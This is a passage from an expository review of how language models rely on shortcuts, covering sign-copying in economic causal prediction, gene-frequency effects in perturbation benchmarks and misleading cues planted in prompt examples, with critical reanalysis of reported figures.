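Without an example, the models have no sign to copy, but they still score 27.5 points lower on the mismatched pairs than on the matched ones. So well over half of the original gap comes from the difficulty of the targets, which the bottom row alone would not show. The related example accounts for the remaining 16 points. It raises accuracy by 4.4 points on the matched pairs and lowers it by 11.5 points on the mismatched ones, as we would expect if models tend to predict the sign they see.

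The placebo addresses two other explanations. One is that any extra text distracts the models. It does seem to, since the placebo lowers accuracy by about four points. But accuracy falls equally on both types of pair, so distraction can't explain why the gap between them widens with the related example.

The results count against the other explanation, that models simply repeat whatever sign appeared last. If they did, a placebo with the right sign should raise accuracy on the matched pairs, but accuracy fell by 3.9 points. On average, the sign of an unrelated finding has almost no effect, and models follow the sign mainly when the finding is relevant to the question. Some models could still be copying signs, since others that avoid repeating them could cancel out the effect in the average.

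### Showing the same example with false signs

The related example differs from the placebo in subject, setting and wording as well as relevance, and any of these differences might affect the answer. Lee and colleagues also ran a test that changed only the example's sign. For each pair, they replaced the true sign with each of the three other signs in turn, without telling the models that the new sign was false. Other researchers have similarly flipped the labels of examples in prompts for simpler tasks.

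In 48.82% of cases, a model changed its answer at least once across the three prompts. Only the sign differed between the prompts, so differences between items can't explain the changes. But some of the changes may be random variation between runs, so the researchers also counted how often the answer matched the sign in the prompt, which was 32.29% of the time.

That number needs a baseline, because a model's answer can match a sign without being influenced by it. Suppose the true sign is negative, so the three prompts give the signs positive, none and mixed. A model that always answers "positive" matches one of the three, and it still matches one if we shuffle the signs and keep its answers fixed. A model that copies the signs matches all three before shuffling, but only one on average afterwards. The difference between real and shuffled agreement therefore measures how closely the answers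 follow the signs. It removes the effect of a standing preference for some answers, such as the ideological skew that *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found in the same dataset.

Shuffled agreement was 17.01%, which is below a third because models often give the example's true sign, and none of the three prompts contains it. The excess was 15.28 points (95% confidence interval 13.5 to 17.1). It was larger for the seven open models, whose weights anyone can download (18.9 points), than for the closed models (13.2 points). A model that copied every time would have an excess of about 67 points. So the sign affects the answers, but in most cases the models did not simply copy it.

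### Differences between models

The averages combine models that behave very differently. The table's matched-pair figures follow from the other two scores on true signs. The last column gives accuracy when the example's sign is false.

| | All pairs | Matched | Mismatched | False signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 94.8% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.3% | 84.9% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
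| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5% | 96.6% | 39.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9% | 89.3% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.4% | 96.9% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 28.9% |
| Always copying | 70.1% | 100% | 0% | 10.0% |

(Copying a false sign is right 10% of the time because, on a mismatched pair, one of the three false signs happens to be the target's.)

Qwen3 8B, a small open model, comes close to always copying the sign it is given. It gets 13.7% of the mismatched pairs right, and its accuracy falls to 28.9% when the signs are false. It gets about 70% right on a separate set of questions without examples, so it can often predict a sign but rarely does so when the prompt supplies one. Gemini 3.1 Pro is at the other extreme and gets 80.6% of the mismatched pairs right.

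The overall score is a poor guide to how much a model copies the sign of an earlier finding. GPT-4o mini and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by only three points overall but by 38 points on the mismatched pairs. The score on mismatched pairs can also mislead. Llama 3.3 70B gets only 39.5% of them right, but it is less affected by false signs than GPT-5.2, so many of its errors on these pairs probably come from the difficulty of the targets rather than from copying.

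### Memory and word statistics

Gemini 3.1 Pro might do well because it remembers the studies. Lee and colleagues gave the models the setting, treatment and outcome for 68 findings and asked which paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named the title, an author and the journal for 77.9% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 for 26.5%, and Qwen3 8B for none. A model that remembers the target's result doesn't need the example, so its resistance to a misleading sign might be weak evidence of how it reasons.

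Two results suggest that memory is not the whole explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was no more likely to predict the right sign for papers it could name than for the others. It also scored 82.2% on 101 pairs whose target papers came out after August 2025, compared with 90.6% on the main set. The 19 models averaged 72.2% on the newer pairs and 74.8% on the main set. However, the two sets differ in other ways, and a model can recall a result without being able to name the paper it came from.

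Models might also predict signs from simple associations between words and signs. Lee and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on word frequencies in the settings, treatments and outcomes, then evaluating it on papers outside its training data. On questions without an example, the classifier got at most 46.5% right in economics and 47.3% in finance, while the language models averaged 69.0% and 67.5%. The researchers conclude that simple word cues can't explain the models' performance.

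The comparison with the word classifier is weaker than it looks, because the classifier did worse than a program that always answered "positive" would. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, scored 57% in economics and 56% in finance, and its scores for the individual signs almost exactly match what such a program would get. The classifier probably did worse because the researchers tuned it to do equally well on all four signs, and always answering "positive" does badly by that standard. Its low accuracy is reasonable evidence against simple word cues, but a fairer comparison would use 57% as the baseline.

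The settings may also leave out information needed to predict the effect. When Lee and colleagues allowed 300 words for each setting instead of 100, average accuracy rose by only 0.66 points, so length alone was not the obstacle. In another test, they removed the setting and added "unknown" as an option. GPT-4o chose it for only 6.8% of the economics questions and 9.4% of the finance questions. The model evidently associated many treatments and outcomes with a particular sign, regardless of where or when the study took place. Such associations are often correct, but they will tend to fail on the unusual results that make up much of the mismatched set.

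### Newer models and more reasoning

The newest models in the study include Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison of matched and mismatched pairs for later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. The nearest evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt asked models to forecast effect sizes from the plans that researchers register before a study. She used only studies whose results came out after each model's knowledge cutoff, and she gave the models no example finding.

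On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.021, measured in squared standard deviations of the outcome. Always predicting no effect gave an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers gave 0.035. That average is a much cruder guide than a closely related study, because the other papers were about different subjects. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra. Current models can evidently forecast many effects without an earlier result to copy. We don't know how they would respond if they were given one. A model that forecasts well on its own could ignore a misleading result or give it too much weight.

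More reasoning had little consistent effect on forecast error in Vivalt's study. She reran the forecasts with a lower reasoning setting and a tighter limit on output. On the most recent papers, this raised the error by 8.7% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Opus 4.8 and 2.6% for GPT-6 Astra, though the increase for GPT-6 Astra was not statistically significant. On the full set of papers, the older Opus 4.6 did slightly better with less reasoning. These reruns did not test whether reasoning helps a model resist a misleading sign. A model that reasons for longer could notice more differences between two settings, but it could also find more reasons to trust the example.

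### How economists did

Lee and colleagues gave some of the same questions to the three economists who had checked the dataset. Each answered ten questions of each type.

| | Related example, all pairs | Related example, mismatched pairs | False signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 70.0% | 47.2% | 23.3% |
| Closed models | 68.9% | 36.3% | 50.3% |
| Open models | 61.0% | 22.6% | 39.0% |

With true signs, the economists did about as well as the closed models overall and somewhat better on mismatched pairs, but they did much worse than either group of models when the signs were false. They may have trusted the example more, as people used to relying on published results naturally would. They also disagreed with one another a good deal on the false-sign questions, so some of their errors may have been guesses.

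The economists gave only 30 answers to each type of question, and only some of the 30 with a related example involved mismatched pairs, so these figures are very imprecise. The questions also weren't limited to the economists' own fields. Still, the results suggest that experts might make some of the same errors on mismatched pairs that models do.

### Whether following the sign is a shortcut

A related finding is evidence about a new one, though often weak evidence. Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, used results from 635 evaluations of development programmes to estimate how often one study's result would correctly predict the sign of a similar study's. The estimate for the median combination of programme and outcome was 67%, or 61% in the final version of the work, according to *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design. The probability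 reached 90% for only a few combinations, such as bed nets and malaria, and was only slightly above 50% for most microfinance outcomes. Vivalt (2020) also found that the characteristics of the studies explain an appreciable part of the variation, so a good forecaster would use the details of the setting as well as the earlier result.

In EconCausal, the signs match in 70% of pairs, partly because many findings are positive. If 57% of findings are positive, two unrelated ones will both be positive about a third of the time. The example still seems to carry some information, so a model that ignored it would make a different mistake.

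One way to judge whether models give the example too much weight is to check whether it improves their predictions. A forecaster who weighs evidence well should not do worse, on average, for having more of it. The models score 75.10% without the example and 74.75% with it, a difference far too small to count as a loss. The lack of any gain is more informative, because the example changed many answers. Good use of evidence would produce that result only if nearly every changed answer had been a toss-up.

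We can also work out how often the signs would have to match for the example to pay off. If *p* is the share of matched pairs and the effects on each type stay the same, the example breaks even when

4.42 × p = 11.54 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 72.3%. The actual share is 70.1%, just below that. If a related study predicted the sign only 61% of the time, as in Vivalt's median case, adding it would lower accuracy by about 1.8 points. This is only a rough guide, because her data cover different programmes and she does not use the same four signs.

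The comparison with the placebo is more favourable to the models. The total is 3.6 points higher with the related example than with the placebo, so the example's content does help once we allow for the harm done by extra text. The comparison with no example is more useful for deciding whether to put an earlier study in a prompt, and on these figures adding the study would make no difference on average. The placebo may be a fairer baseline for judging how well a model weighs the study. But the placebo's content may also do harm, because the prompt describes the examples as relevant to the question. A model might therefore look for a connection that doesn't exist, and the comparison would then overstate how much the related example helps.

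The test with false signs is also inconclusive, because a model has no particular reason to suspect that a sign is false. The prompt warns that related findings may have different signs, but it presents the false sign as what the study found. In the question about government spending, for example, GPT-5.2 was told that the earlier study had found a negative effect on output. It still predicted a positive effect, and attributed the negative result to monetary and fiscal policies in that study that it thought did not apply in the new setting. Although the study had actually found a positive effect, GPT-5.2 did what the task asks by treating the reported sign as evidence and judging that other evidence outweighed it.

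The controls show that the sign of a related finding changes models' answers, and that neither hard targets, extra text nor a fixed preference for one answer fully explains the effect. "Shortcut" seems the right word for Qwen3 8B's behavior, because the model follows the sign almost regardless of the setting. For the stronger models, the evidence is compatible with giving published results reasonable, if sometimes excessive, weight. A more direct test would tell models how often related findings had matched the sign of their targets in the past, with a rate of 50% in some prompts and 90% in others. A model that weighs the evidence should follow the sign much more often at 90%, while one that just copies the sign would follow it about equally often at both rates.

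## A standing preference for one answer, tested within matched groups

A language model can favour one sign even when the prompt contains no earlier finding to copy. In the parking example, it might answer "fall" to every question about parking fees, whether the town raised or cut them. The cue is then the subject of the question, and the shortcut is a standing preference for one answer on that subject. Researchers test for this preference with groups of questions that are alike in everything but the true answer. Within such a group, the preference doesn't help the model, because it gives every question the same answer.

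Cell biology suits this test well because biologists can try hundreds of interventions and measure the same gene each time. Economists rarely have that many studies of one effect, so the matched groups in economics are only roughly alike.

### Predicting how genes respond

A gene's *expression* is how actively a cell uses it. Biologists can apply a *perturbation*, such as turning down one gene or adding a drug, and measure how the expression of thousands of other genes changes. The experiments are expensive, so a model that could predict the results would help biologists choose which to run.

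In *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language*, Wu, Littman and colleagues (2025) turned the results of such experiments into a question set called PerturbQA. In one task, a model must predict whether turning down one gene changes the expression of another. In a second task, limited to gene pairs where expression changed, it must predict whether expression went up or down. The perturbations in the test questions do not appear in the training data.

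Some genes, such as stress-response genes, react to many perturbations, while others rarely do. A model can therefore do well on the first task by using the gene-frequency shortcut, which considers only the responding gene and ignores which gene the experimenters turned down.

### How a pooled score rewards the shortcut

These studies mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive item higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

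Suppose we test ten perturbations on each of two genes. Gene A changes in eight of the ten cases and gene B in two. A program that knows only these rates gives every question about A a score of 0.8 and every question about B a score of 0.2. Ten of the questions are positive and ten are negative, which makes 100 positive-negative pairs to compare.

| Positive item | Negative item | Comparisons | Result | Points |
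|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | Gene B | 8 × 8 = 64 | Positive scores higher | 64 |
| Gene A | Gene A | 8 × 2 = 16 | Tie | 8 |
| Gene B | Gene B | 2 × 8 = 16 | Tie | 8 |
| Gene B | Gene A | 2 × 2 = 4 | Positive scores lower | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 80/100 = 0.80, although the program has no information about the perturbations. If we compute the AUROC for each gene separately, every comparison is a tie and the program scores 0.50. If the rates were nine out of ten and one out of ten, the pooled score would rise to 0.90, but the score within each gene would still be 0.50.

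Wu and colleagues anticipated this problem. The official PerturbQA score is an AUROC computed separately for each responding gene and then averaged.

### Scores within each gene

In *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two ways of scoring differ. Their labels are "changed" and "unchanged", so their results apply to the first task but not to direction. They used PerturbQA and a set of drug experiments on C32, a skin cancer cell line. Their baseline scores each gene by how often it changed in the training data.

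| | Drugs, pooled | Drugs, within gene | K562, pooled | K562, within gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene frequency | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| STATE | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| PerturbDiff | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, standard prompt | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, contrasting evidence | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Contrasting evidence, no language model | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

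(K562 is one of the PerturbQA cell lines. Yuan and colleagues multiply a language model's score by the share of questions it answered, which can push it below 0.5. The Qwen rows divide by that share.)

STATE and PerturbDiff are specialised models trained on cell data. Their pooled scores on the drug experiments are nearly perfect, which makes the problem look almost solved, but the models do no better than chance within each gene.

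Yuan and colleagues conclude that language models rely on gene frequency too. The drug results fit this. Qwen3.5 9B scores 0.86 on the pooled data and 0.54 within genes, and it could have estimated gene frequency from its prompt, which could include results for other drugs on the same gene. The K562 results fit less well. A model that followed gene frequency there would score near 0.95 on the pooled data, but Qwen scores 0.54, so it seems to have had little useful information of any kind.

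Some of the smaller models also had a cruder preference, for "yes". Mistral 7B predicted that the gene would change for 92.1% of the drug questions it answered, when the true share was 29.0%. Yuan and colleagues think that a model asked to explain a possible effect can nearly always produce a plausible mechanism, and then treats the explanation as evidence. But GPT-5.4 mini, the strongest language model they tested, answered "yes" only 17.3% of the time, so the tendency is not general.

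### Comparing similar perturbations

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, called CORE, gives the model evidence about the perturbation as well as the gene.

1. Find perturbations similar to the one in the question, using a large graph of known relations between drugs, genes and diseases.
2. Look up whether each of them changed the gene in the question.
3. Weight each result by similarity, and add up the weights for "changed" (V⁺) and "unchanged" (V⁻).
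4. Show the model both groups, along with the score V⁺/(V⁺ + V⁻).

One question was whether gemfibrozil, a drug that alters fat metabolism, changes the gene GADD45B. With the standard prompt, Qwen3.5 9B wrongly answered yes. Evidence from similar drugs had a weight of 0.382 for a change and 3.346 against, giving a score of about 0.10. When given this evidence, the model put the probability of a change at 0.095.

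The evidence seems to account for most of the performance. A simple program that averages this score with the scores of genes that respond alike, without any language model, reached 0.70 within genes on average across the four PerturbQA cell lines. On K562, it did better than every language model that received the same evidence. A language model can also be overconfident when the evidence is weak. In one case, the graph did not cover the drug directly and the program's score was only 0.41, but Qwen3.5 9B put the probability of a change at 1.0 and was wrong.

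Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs*, found something similar when predicting the size of changes across all genes. Earlier machine-learning models often did worse than the average of the training data, this task's counterpart to gene frequency. Averaging the measured effects of related genes beat all but one of the trained models they compared. In a system where a language model chose the related genes, dropping the choices that were not in a standard knowledge graph did not change performance.

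Scoring within genes removes only the shortcut that depends on the responding gene. Some perturbations affect far more genes than others, for instance when they disable something the cell needs to survive. A model that gave those perturbations a high score for every gene would beat 0.50 within each gene, without using any information about the particular pair. This shortcut might also raise the CORE program's score. A stricter baseline would combine how often the gene responds with how many genes similar perturbations affect.

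### Up or down

The second PerturbQA task is closer to the economic questions, because the model must predict the sign of a known effect. Without related experimental results, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on the four cell lines, which is about chance. Wu and colleagues' system, SUMMER, adds summaries of what is known about both genes and up to 15 results from related experiments.

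Two later systems also use small models. *Progressive Multi-Agent Reasoning for Biological Perturbation Prediction* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes PBio-Agent, which divides the work among several copies of a model and answers questions about the easier genes first so that it can reuse the reasoning for harder ones. *Enhancing Biological Reasoning in LLMs via Synthetic Reasoning Traces* (Phillips, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2025) describes SynthPert, a model fine-tuned on written explanations of experimental results.

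| Direction of change, AUROC within genes | K562 | RPE1 | HepG2 | Jurkat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, answering directly | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SUMMER | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| PBio-Agent | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| SynthPert | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Each comparison is between two perturbations of the same gene, so a gene's usual tendency to go up cannot raise these scores. The later systems therefore have some ability to tell perturbations apart, though a modest one. SUMMER could have gained by copying the most common sign among the related results, but Wu and colleagues tested that rule separately, and it scored 0.50 on every cell line. A score of exactly 0.50 everywhere may mean only that the rule gave nearly all pairs the same score, which would make it a weak control.

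Kim and colleagues also built LINCSQA, a set of questions about whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's expression. Without the agent system, eight language models mostly scored near 0.50, ranging from 0.41 to 0.66 across tissues. PBio-Agent reached 0.81 for skin. But LINCSQA pools different genes from the same tissue, so a gene's usual direction of change could contribute to that score in a way it cannot on PerturbQA.

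### When most genes do not change

Overall accuracy can hide a standing preference even more than a pooled AUROC can. Phillips and colleagues combined the two PerturbQA tasks into one question with three possible answers (up, down or unchanged). The correct answer is "unchanged" for about 85% of the items, so always answering "unchanged" gives an accuracy of about 85%.

SynthPert is an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on explanations written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which was given the result of each experiment and asked to explain the mechanism. A second model graded the explanations, and only those it rated excellent were used for training. SynthPert reached 89% accuracy, compared with 52% for o4-mini.

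| | Accuracy | Unchanged found | Up found | Down found | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unchanged" | about 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| SynthPert before fine-tuning | 15% | 12% | 32% | 38% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 52% | 54% | 62% | 23% | 46% |
| SynthPert | 89% | 97% | 14% | 53% | 55% |

SynthPert beats the constant answer by only about four points. It finds 14% of the genes that went up, while o4-mini finds 62% but also predicts "up" for many genes that did not go up. If the three answers count equally, SynthPert's lead over o4-mini shrinks from 37 points to about 8. Before fine-tuning, SynthPert had the opposite preference and predicted that nearly every gene would change.

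Phillips and colleagues checked whether SynthPert had merely learned how common each answer was by retraining it on data in which each answer made up a third of the examples. It performed about the same. On the changed-or-unchanged task, SynthPert's within-gene AUROC is 0.70 to 0.79, well above SUMMER's. So it has learned more than the proportions, but the 89% figure greatly overstates how much.

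Testing on a new type of cell does not remove either problem. SynthPert scored 87% on a cell line missing from its training data, but the correct answer for about 86% of those items is "unchanged". Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *PertMind*, trained a model by rewarding correct answers about drugs, and argue that this favours reasoning over reliance on the gene's identity or the most common answer. They held out five cell lines for testing, but the same genes and drugs can appear in training, and a gene that responds to most drugs in one type of cell may well do so in another. A correct answer also earns the same reward whether the model reasoned about the drug or relied on the gene's usual response, so only a test that compares items about the same gene could distinguish the two.

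### Contested economic effects

Economists disagree along political lines about the sign of some effects. Those who favour free markets expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment, because labour becomes more expensive. Those who favour government intervention may expect employment to hold steady or rise, because workers spend more or find better-suited jobs. Lee and colleagues tested whether language models are more accurate when the published result fits one of these views rather than the other.

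The findings come from EconCausal, the dataset behind the sign-copying test. Four language models, which did not see the results, gave the sign that a pro-intervention view and a pro-market view would each predict. The models' majority votes for the two views differed on 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total. The published sign matched one of the two predictions in 878 of these, the pro-intervention one in 507 cases and the pro-market one in 371. Two economics professors checked a sample of 126 classifications; one accepted 94% of them and the other 98%.

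Across 20 models, average accuracy was 70.3% when the true sign fitted the pro-intervention view and 59.8% when it fitted the pro-market view. The gap was about 20 points in health care and 15 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1 point in trade. Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference.

The pro-market items might be harder. To check this, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each item from 1 to 5, then paired items from the two sides that had the same policy area and rating. This left 352 items on each side. Accuracy was 59.5% on the pro-market items and 69.0% on the others, a gap only one point smaller than before matching.

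These pairs are much less alike than two perturbations of the same gene. They concern different treatments and outcomes, and a five-point difficulty rating can miss many of the differences between them. GPT-5 mini was also given the true sign when it rated the items, and it has a pro-intervention gap of its own. It may have rated pro-market results as harder because they ran against its own predictions, in which case the matching would remove some of the preference it was meant to isolate.

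The pro-intervention advantage could also arise if the models favour positive signs and these are more common on one side. Lee and colleagues checked this with a regression that controlled for the true sign as well as the model, policy area and difficulty. Adding the true sign reduced the estimated advantage by about a tenth, and the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.5 times as high for pro-intervention items.

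### Politics or base rates

The models' preference might instead reflect the evidence. Of the 878 published signs, 57.7% fit the pro-intervention view. When a model's prediction matched one of the two views, it matched the pro-intervention one 59.5% of the time. A forecaster who is unsure about a case should lean towards the more common result, and will then be right more often when that result is the correct one.

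The size of the gap fits this explanation well. The average model got 29.7% of the 507 pro-intervention items wrong, or about 151, and 40.2% of the 371 pro-market items, or about 149, so it made almost the same number of mistakes on each side. If each mistake had meant choosing the other side's sign, its predictions would have had almost the same proportions as the published results. We would expect a gap of about ten points from an imperfect forecaster whose predictions match those proportions.

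The difficulty matching does not rule this out. It makes the two sides equal in number, but the models answered each question separately and could not know that, so they would still lean towards the result that is more common in the literature. The matched comparison is good evidence that the models have a preference, but it does little to establish where that preference came from. Publication may also have affected the 57.7% figure, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, since journals do not publish a random sample of true effects.

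Base rates are a weaker explanation for the differences between models. Three of the 20 models were slightly more accurate on the pro-market items: Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.9 and Gemini 3 Flash by 0.4. Gemini 3 Flash got about 83% right on both sides, so it may rarely fall back on a default answer. But Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both got about 70% of the 878 items right, and GPT-5.2 was 10.2 points more accurate on the pro-intervention items. Two equally accurate forecasters working from the same base rate should not differ that much. Qwen3 8B, which nearly always copied the sign of a related finding, had the largest gap, at 20.3 points.

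Lee and colleagues also compared two Qwen models before and after *instruction tuning*, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The last two columns show how far the wrong answers leaned towards the pro-intervention side, as a percentage of all errors.

| | Accuracy gap before | Accuracy gap after | Lean of errors before | Lean of errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +9.9 | +20.3 | +1.9 | +16.9 |
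| Qwen3 14B | +11.5 | +16.4 | −2.0 | +9.6 |

Before instruction tuning, both models had an accuracy gap, but their errors were nearly balanced, as the base-rate explanation predicts. Afterwards, the errors were clearly skewed to one side. Base rates may therefore explain the original gap, with later training adding a preference that the published results do not justify. Two models from one family are weak evidence for a general claim, and the Claude results suggest that other companies' training can have the opposite effect.

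Finally, Lee and colleagues tried to shift the preference by adding one solved example to the prompt. If examples worked well, one with a pro-market finding should have helped on the pro-market items. Closed models averaged 66.5% on those items with a pro-market example and 66.9% with a pro-intervention one. Open models averaged 57.0% and 55.2%. Some individual models moved by more than ten points, but in both directions, and each figure comes from fewer than 160 questions, which differed between the two conditions. The examples' signs may have had so little influence because the examples shared only a broad topic with the question, whereas those in the sign-copying test concerned nearly the same effect.

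## Misleading patterns placed in the examples of a prompt

Published findings come with whatever regularities they happen to have, and researchers have to work out afterwards how much a cue contributed to a model's errors. A more controlled approach is to plant the cue. The researcher chooses demonstrations in which an irrelevant feature always goes with one label, then asks about an item where the feature appears but the other label is correct. Here is a complete prompt of this kind, for sorting film reviews:

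```
Label each film review as positive or negative.

Review: The cast is superb and the ending moved me. water
Label: positive

Review: I checked my watch every ten minutes.
Label: negative

Review: A funny, generous film from start to finish. water
Label: positive

Review: The plot makes no sense and the songs are worse.
Label: negative

Review: Two hours of my life that I will never get back. water
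Label:
```

The word "water" follows both positive reviews and neither of the negative ones. The last review is negative, so the cue points to the wrong label and the item is mismatched.

A wrong answer could also mean that the model misread the review or that the stray word confused it. Researchers therefore also run the test with "water" only in the examples and then only in the last review. If accuracy falls much further when the word is in both places, the model has picked up the link from the examples. Researchers can also report the *shortcut rate*, the share of mismatched items on which the model gives the answer the shortcut predicts. This equals the error rate when there are two labels, but with more labels it separates errors that follow the cue from other errors.

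### Trigger words

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) ran this test on six models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, with four examples in each prompt. The cue was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut". On a set of film reviews, the accuracy of OPT-13B fell from 96% to 75% with the word and to 62% with the sentence. Putting the cue only in the examples or only in the test item usually changed accuracy by less than five points. Accuracy also fell sharply when only one of eight examples contained the cue. A writing style also worked as a cue.

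Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on misleading patterns in a prompt's examples, but this trend is less clear in their results for the OPT models, averaged over four datasets.

| OPT model | Drop with the word, in points | Drop with the sentence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13B | 18.9 | 32.9 |

When the misleading pattern was a word, the largest model lost about twice as much accuracy as the smallest, but model size made little difference when the pattern was a sentence. The larger models also started from higher accuracy, so their accuracy could fall further.

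### Flipped labels

Another early test reversed the labels in the examples, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and vice versa. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei, Wei and colleagues gave models 16 such examples per label and scored the answers against the ordinary labels. Accuracy would fall below 50% if a model followed the examples and stay at its usual level if it ignored them.

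When the labels in the prompt's examples were flipped, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the actual drop was about 84% of that from a full reversal. Small models barely changed their answers. Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow the flipped labels. Accuracy fell as low as 31% for Google's PaLM models but did not fall below chance for the instruction-tuned versions.

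Wei and colleagues treated following the flipped labels as an ability that appears in larger models, while Tang and colleagues treated following the trigger word as a weakness that grows with model size. In both cases the model adopts a pattern from the examples, and the researchers differ only in what they think it should have done.

Later work suggests that small models respond to flipped labels too. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5% with eight correct examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. With only two labels, a score near 50% could mean the model followed the examples half the time or was guessing. The results on news stories are more informative because there were four topics. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of answers matched the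 flipped label. The remaining 35% matched neither the correct label nor the flipped one, so the examples seem to have disrupted the model's classification more than they taught it the new labels.

Krishna Kumar concludes, partly from a "semantic override rate" of zero, that models of this size cannot learn flipped labels. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which always differ, so every model would score zero. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored answers against the flipped labels instead. All its models, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned the flipped labels from the examples on the tasks tested.

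### One wrong example

Flipping every label leaves the examples consistent with one another. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, instead changed just one of up to eight examples. In one task, the model had to infer an arithmetic operation from the examples and apply it to new numbers. The altered example used a different operation, such as multiplication where the others used addition.

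Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points across two tasks and four small models, and by as much as 58 points in one case. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, it used the operation from the altered example 81% of the time. The size of the drop also depended on the altered example's position in the prompt.

These errors are hard to justify. If each example independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, seven examples against one favour the majority operation by at least 19⁶ to 1, or about 47 million to 1.

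### Repeated answers

Infants of about 8 to 12 months who have repeatedly found a toy under box A often keep reaching for box A even after watching someone hide the toy under box B. Psychologists call this the *A-not-B error*. Han, Song and colleagues (2024) adapted this test for language models in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, using two-option multiple-choice questions. The correct answer to every example in the prompt was A, and the correct answer to the final question was B. They compared accuracy on these prompts with accuracy on ordinary prompts, whose examples had a mix of A and B answers.

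| Accuracy with 25 examples | Arithmetic, mixed | Arithmetic, all A | Common sense, mixed | Common sense, all A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 28% | 24% | 92% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 6% | 92% | 62% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 50% | 28% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 86% | 92% | 98% | 96% |

Han and colleagues report the largest drop as 83.3%, which is the fall from 36% to 6% relative to the original score. Each score comes from 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

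A model's existing bias toward one letter can also distort the results. Qwen1.5 7B did better on arithmetic when the answer to every example was A. When Han and colleagues changed the option labels to C and D, repeating the same answer in every example lowered the model's accuracy by about a third, so the model was probably already biased toward the letter B. Llama 3 8B may have had the opposite bias, since it scored well below the 50% expected from guessing even when the examples had mixed answers.

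Smaller models lost more accuracy on average, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues reported. Asking for an explanation did not solve the problem. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on arithmetic still fell from 48% without examples to 18% with 25. Han and colleagues also gave the task to four mathematics students and found a difference of at most 2 percentage points, but that sample is too small for a useful comparison.

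Guessing A is somewhat reasonable when a model can't solve a problem and the prompt has just shown 25 answers of A. This may be why the effect was largest in arithmetic, where most of the models were weakest, and slight on science questions that they nearly always got right. It doesn't justify Llama 3 8B's fall from 92% to 62% on common sense questions, because the model could answer most of them without the clue.

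### Length as a cue

Trigger words are artificial, but real examples can differ in length by accident. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) made length a cue without changing any text. For datasets with two labels, they took the longest examples of one label and the shortest of the other, usually 16 in total. They sorted the test items into six groups by length and measured accuracy for each label in each group.

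A model that has learned to use length as a cue should do better on long items with one label and on short items with the other. If long items were simply harder, accuracy would fall with length for both labels. Schoch and Ji found this difference between labels in models from five families with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. It generally began to appear at around eight examples and grew stronger with more. On one dataset, an average length difference of about three words between the labels was enough to produce it. The effect did not consistently grow or shrink with model size.

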